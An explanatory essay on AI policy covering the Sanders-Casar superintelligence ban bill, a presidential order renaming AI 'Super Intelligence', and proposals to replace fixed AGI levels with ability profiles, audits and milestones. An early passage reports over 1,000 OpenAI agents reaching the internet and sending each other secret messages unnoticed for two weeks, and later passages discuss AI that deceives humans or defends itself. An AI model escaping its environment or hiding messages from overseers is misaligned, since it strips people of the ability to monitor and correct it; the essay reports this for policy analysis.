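Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cite the companies' own safety promises to argue for a law. A press release from Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes earlier pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. The sponsors accuse all three of taking no "meaningful steps" to honour them. That is too strong for Anthropic, which did add protections, but its retreat in February supports their wider point about voluntary rules.

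Their other argument is that companies are already losing control. The press release describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is a strong argument for outside supervision, but it doesn't depend on whether the agents were superintelligent.

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By including systems that only match humans, it would have banned what most researchers call AGI. The bill they introduced on 23 September covered a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI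 and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

Even the later wording, as Stan reports it, doesn't specify whether a system must outperform typical people or the best experts. That wording is also close to the charter's definition of AGI, so the bill might forbid nearly the same thing that OpenAI was founded to build. A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performed on other tasks.

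The bill's reach depends even more on its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. A system with any one of the six would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five, which are the ability to:

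- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that these traits cover AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more systems, since any chatbot that passes a Turing test has deceived its judges.

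Anthropic's policy has a threshold for nearly the same ability as the research trait, and it shows how much the wording matters. Under the February wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November 2026, METR estimated that the rate of progress for Anthropic had doubled. According to Reason, METR was measuring progress on well-specified tasks against a later baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

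A prosecutor could reasonably call that "greatly" accelerating research. Whether it crosses Anthropic's threshold is less clear. If AI caused more than half of the increase but not all of it, AI alone raised the pace to more than 1.5 times the earlier rate but did not double it. But METR's comparison period is later than most of Anthropic's. If progress was already a third faster by then, even 1.5 times that rate would be twice the pace of 2018 to 2024.

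The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover existing AI because they consider it dangerous. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he singled out the ban on precursor traits as a strength. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Companies could then apply for a charter, but the ban on precursor traits has no end date. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to make an illegal model legal by removing the trait.

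A company can remove a trait only after someone has found it. Companies often learn what a model can do by training and testing it, and by then they have already developed the system and possess it. Reason adds that the criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a researcher would want to know beforehand how much deception or acceleration counts.

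The limit on computing is far clearer, but it would quickly become outdated. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then after two years they could match a model at the limit with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and the pause wouldn't apply to them. An unchanged limit would increasingly apply to models because of their size rather than their abilities.

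Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban goes too far. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly builds better AI. That bill would need to define the term, which the first bill uses only once and doesn't explain, according to Reason.

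### One name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for all AI. The order directs agencies to use the term on websites and in reports, letters and other documents that aren't laws. Trump had said the week before that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

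Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law rather than creating a new legal category, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the order's term "Super Intelligence" now includes spam filters and programs that suggest films.

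Usage has split as a result. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls a project an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for frontier language models that have reached or nearly reached the "high bar of super intelligence".

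The Sanders-Casar bill has its own definition, so the order doesn't make spam filters illegal under it. The danger is in documents that don't define the word. Suppose a hospital asks its suppliers whether their products contain superintelligence. A firm that sells scheduling software could honestly answer yes if it followed the government's usage and no if it followed Bostrom's.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence", which could make the problem permanent. If Congress kept the present meaning, a later law that restricted "super intelligence" without redefining it would apply to nearly every program that makes a prediction. Agencies would have used the term for two different things if Congress chose a narrower meaning.

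### Who can change the threshold?

| Rule | Who decides whether a system qualifies | On what evidence | Who can revise the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | Not public | OpenAI and Microsoft together |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Tests and arguments, sometimes with outside review | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
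| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department, with courts in criminal cases | A listed trait, superhuman performance or the amount of computing | Congress |
| "Super Intelligence" order | Hardly anyone needs to, since all AI qualifies | The existing legal definition of AI | The president for agency usage, Congress for the law |

OpenAI and Microsoft could each refuse a change to the threshold that would hurt them. This protected the companies from each other but did nothing for the public, on whose behalf OpenAI had wanted to keep AGI separate. The public had no say when the clause disappeared.

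Anthropic can revise its rules much faster. It corrected its threshold for self-copying models after 13 months, and Congress would probably have taken longer. But Anthropic can save money and time by weakening a rule, and its own board approves the changes. Outsiders can read the published changelog and criticise what the company changed, but only afterwards or at the last moment.

A mistake in a criminal law would do more damage, because courts would have to keep applying it until Congress acted. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so the sponsors have a reason to replace "greatly accelerate" with a number. A number would give researchers fair warning, but it could be out of date within a few years, as the limit on computing shows.

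## What could take the place of fixed levels?

Researchers have suggested several alternatives to fixed levels. Evaluators could publish a separate score for each ability, agree in advance how to revise a scale, or track particular events, such as the automation of AI research. Another option is to give up AGI as a goal.

### A score for each ability

Google DeepMind's 2023 matrix gave each system one overall level. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at the same company proposed a "cognitive profile" with a score for each of ten faculties taken from research on the human mind. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the other eight.

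| Faculty | What it covers | Short of good tests in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | No |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | No |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Yes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Yes |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | No |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | No |
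| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Yes |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach | Only according to the announcement |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | No |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding well | Yes |

To build a profile, evaluators would give many tests of each faculty to both the system and a large sample of people. The system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. The tests should be unpublished, so that the system can't have learned the answers in training. An independent organisation should check the tests and the results.

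The comparison group would be a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, not just the skilled adults used in the 2023 levels, and this can change a score a lot. Suppose 1,000 adults take a test of coding knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues count as part of memory, and only 50 of them can program. A system beats the 950 who can't and 10 of the 50 who can. That puts it at the 96th percentile of the whole sample, which would be Expert on the old scale, but only at the 20th percentile of the programmers, which is Emerging. Everyone uses attention, so the two baselines would give similar scores on a test of it.

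Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher. It would be one in eleven if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on any faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", a description that would also apply to most people.

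Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, but this can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. The researchers would give the same tools to the people it is compared with, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

The three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems. To get the missing tests built, they announced a $200,000 competition covering learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One winner, Turn Bench, tests executive functions with short games. In one game, a player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. A small Claude model spent five days on a farm that could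 no longer be finished in time, and kept building it even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

That is a recognisable failure of planning, but it can't yet be expressed as a percentile. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, Turn Bench co-creator zxsimon reports trying the games on five people, who found them trivial. zxsimon also doubts that scores on a test like this predict how well a model does real work.

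Other tests fill some of the gaps. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared models with people who had at least a secondary education, and found that the best models matched people on many functions but were behind in metacognition and self-awareness. ARC-AGI-3 already tests learning, though GPT-6 Astra has scored nearly full marks on it with one harness.

Three of the framework's authors also worked on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, most of which are kept private. But models can't use tools on that exam, and its categories, such as counting objects and reading charts, don't correspond to the ten faculties.

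It is also hard to know whether a test measures the ability it is named after. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with people on psychological tasks, cites an example from the n-back task, a standard test of working memory in which a person says whether the current item matches the one a few steps earlier. A model may score poorly because it misunderstood the instructions rather than because its memory is poor, so a profile built from such tests could give precise scores for the wrong abilities.

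A contract or law that depends on whether a system is AGI needs a yes or no, which even a good profile of ten percentiles wouldn't provide. Burnell and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown how much a weakness in each faculty matters in practice, so they want companies to also test a system on the actual job before using it.

### What driving automation shows about revising a scale

Another approach is to keep the levels but decide beforehand who may change them and how. The best-known example is J3016, the standard in which SAE International, a professional body for engineers, published its levels of driving automation in January 2014. When Google DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI in 2023, they cited SAE's levels as a model for clear discussion of policy and progress.

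| Level | Who does the driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | A car with a blind-spot alarm |
| 1: Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2: Partial automation | The system steers and controls speed, and the person watches the road | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
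| 3: Conditional automation | The system drives in set conditions, and the person takes over when asked | A traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away |
| 4: High automation | The system drives in set conditions and can reach safety without help | A driverless taxi in one city |
| 5: Full automation | The system drives wherever a person could | A car that needs no driver on any ordinary road |

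The levels describe how a person and a system divide the work, not how well either does it. A bad Level 4 taxi could crash more often than a good Level 2 car, and the standard states that a higher number doesn't mean a better or more advanced system. The scale is useful to courts and insurers because it helps them determine whether the person was supposed to be watching the road.

SAE revised the standard in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, and kept the same six levels each time. The 2014 version described where a system could drive as "some" or "all driving modes". In 2016 SAE replaced this with the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is built for. The American road-safety regulator dropped its own five-level scale that year and adopted SAE's. The 2018 revision mostly clarified the wording. In 2021 SAE defined remote driving,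 gave Levels 1 and 2 the shared name "driver support", and explained more fully how Level 3 differs from Level 4.

Each version of the SAE standard has a date, so a contract can cite the April 2021 version and keep its meaning when SAE publishes another. Old classifications also remain mostly valid because the divisions between levels have barely moved. People who use the term "AGI" have no dated version to cite and can't rely on old classifications remaining valid.

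The revisions didn't end the confusion. Car makers advertise "Level 2+", although the standard has no level between 2 and 3. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" while telling California's regulator that it was Level 2. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a prototype taxi can count as Level 4 even with an employee behind the wheel ready to prevent a crash. Level 4 covers both a shuttle on a single street and a taxi service across a city, so a company could make years of progress without reaching a new level.

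A scale for AGI would be harder to maintain than SAE's scale for driving automation. Driving is one job, and people largely agree on what it involves, so SAE's committee could improve its definitions without reopening that question. With AGI, people still disagree about which abilities matter.

### Auditing the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, offers a way to judge whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle public disputes. Its framework, DAF-AGI, gives a definition a grade of low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

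- **Testability:** competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
- **Generality:** the definition requires a breadth of abilities that nobody can narrow after seeing the results.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether a system has to set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Standard of comparison:** it specifies which people, or which other standard, the system has to match.
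- **Stability:** the rule keeps its meaning over time, and any revision applies only to later results.

The grades for the main families of definition are as follows.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
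| Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric test | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of these measures of progress gets a high grade for stability. Google DeepMind's levels lose marks because the company has no fixed procedure for revising them. ARC Prize openly explained why it changed from the first ARC-AGI benchmark to the second, but scores on the two can't be compared directly, which can make progress harder to follow.

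A separate audit, which gives no grade, records who writes, certifies and may revise the definition, who profits from it, and whether outsiders can appeal. An audit of SAE's levels would record that many of the engineers on SAE's committees work for car companies, and that manufacturers assign the levels to their own systems. These facts don't make the levels wrong, but they help a government see where problems might arise.

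The audit is meant partly for countries that regulate AI with definitions written abroad. They can reasonably adopt a foreign standard if they can check it, contest changes to it and abandon it. A national definition wouldn't be enough by itself, since a ministry or a favoured local company can also change it to suit its own interests.

The main weakness of DAF-AGI is that its only author assigned all the grades. Two people who assigned the three grades at random would agree on about 8 of the 25 marks in the table, so independent scorers would have to agree on many more to show that the criteria work. The paper acknowledges that nobody has run such a test.

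The framework also offers no way to choose between good definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric test and Chollet's measure get identical grades, although GPT-6 Astra does very well on an ARC benchmark and probably fails the psychometric test because of its memory. A regulator would still have to decide which of the two abilities matters for its rule.

### Milestones that matter in themselves

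A regulator worried about engineered diseases could write a rule about AI that can engineer diseases instead of one about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several milestones based on specific capabilities like this alongside their test for AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on systems such as power grids. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. These milestones can arrive in any order, and a system with no long-term memory might still qualify as Cyberwarfare AI.

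"Recursive AI", which could develop better AI entirely without people, gets the most attention because it could bring the others closer. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lifland and colleagues forecast something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written thresholds for faster AI research into their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the pace of 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's highest threshold, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

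The simplest way to measure this is to give agents research tasks and count how many they finish unaided, as OpenAI does with tasks from its own staff's work. METR's time horizon is a similar measure for tasks of different lengths. But speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If AI makes part of the work ten times faster and the steps have to be done in order, the project still takes at least as long as the steps AI didn't speed up.

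| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 56% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 89% | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |

On these assumptions, a company would reach a twofold speed-up when AI accelerated just over half of the work, but a fivefold speed-up would require AI to accelerate 89% of it. The remaining work might include waiting for computers to finish an experiment, and a smarter researcher can't always shorten that wait. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure their thresholds against different baseline periods, so the same measured pace could be a different multiple for each.

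Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper than timing their work, but unreliable. In a 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now, but the gap between measured and believed speed is still a good reason to time people rather than ask them.

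Milestones like these are easier to act on than AGI because each one has its own reason for concern. A laboratory can prepare for a model that helps make pathogens without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. But a list covers only the dangers someone thought of, and "without people" can be as vague as "human-level". A company could deny that it has automated its research if one engineer still approves the budget. The company also holds most of the evidence, so outsiders would need access to its records to check its claim.

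### Should researchers aim for something else?

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, meaning AI that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do useful things that people can't. It doesn't have to do everything from the start. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new task and by the range of tasks it can learn.

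Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly that specialists outperform generalists when resources are limited. A species adapted to many environments is seldom the best adapted to any one of them, and firms that do a job worse than their competitors tend to disappear. They expect the same of AI, because a system that uses capacity on unrelated tasks has less left for the one that matters. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, and world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions.

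They say a useful definition must be possible to achieve, consistent with its name, and possible to assess. In their judgment, every existing definition in their table fails at least one of these tests. The table lists the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once attributed to Morris and colleagues, who had only discussed it. They reject the first entry as inconsistent with its name and the second as impossible to assess. They reject most of the other definitions as inconsistent because those definitions treat human abilities as general. Calling the goal "human-level AI" would remove that fault without changing what researchers do.

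Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss this as a quarrel about words. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because people who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a fair warning, but SAI also has trouble with their third test, because they don't say which tasks are "important" or who decides. For example, learning a language with 200 remaining speakers is very important to those speakers but not to most companies.

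The 2026 results also weaken the case for specialised systems. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm despite being a general model, though a specialised system might have done so more cheaply. DAF-AGI's question about who gains applies here too. LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, founded a company that develops world models, but his interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

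Others would drop AGI without choosing one concept to replace it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will not transform the economy upon reaching any particular level of ability, because firms and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. If they are right, an announcement of AGI is the wrong signal for a government to wait for before acting.

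New names can also cause confusion. In the same year that Goldfeder and colleagues proposed SAI, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) used the similar term in its title for systems that need no settings chosen by people. A reader who saw "adaptive AI" in a newspaper could hardly tell which was meant.

The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is that people already know roughly what it refers to. The DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays on AI and society, uses it to introduce its work to readers outside the field. Its essay "Economic policy for AGI" assesses eleven policies for dealing with disruption that AI might cause. An official can compare those policies without knowing whether AGI requires a perfect memory, but would have more trouble finding them if every author used a different term.

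*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports this use by distinguishing definitions that only have to help people talk to one another from those that have to settle a dispute. The first kind can be vaguer. A parliamentary committee can hold a useful hearing on "AGI and jobs" even if its members have slightly different machines in mind. A law that paid for retraining once AGI arrived would need something a statistical office could count, such as how many bookkeepers had lost their jobs.
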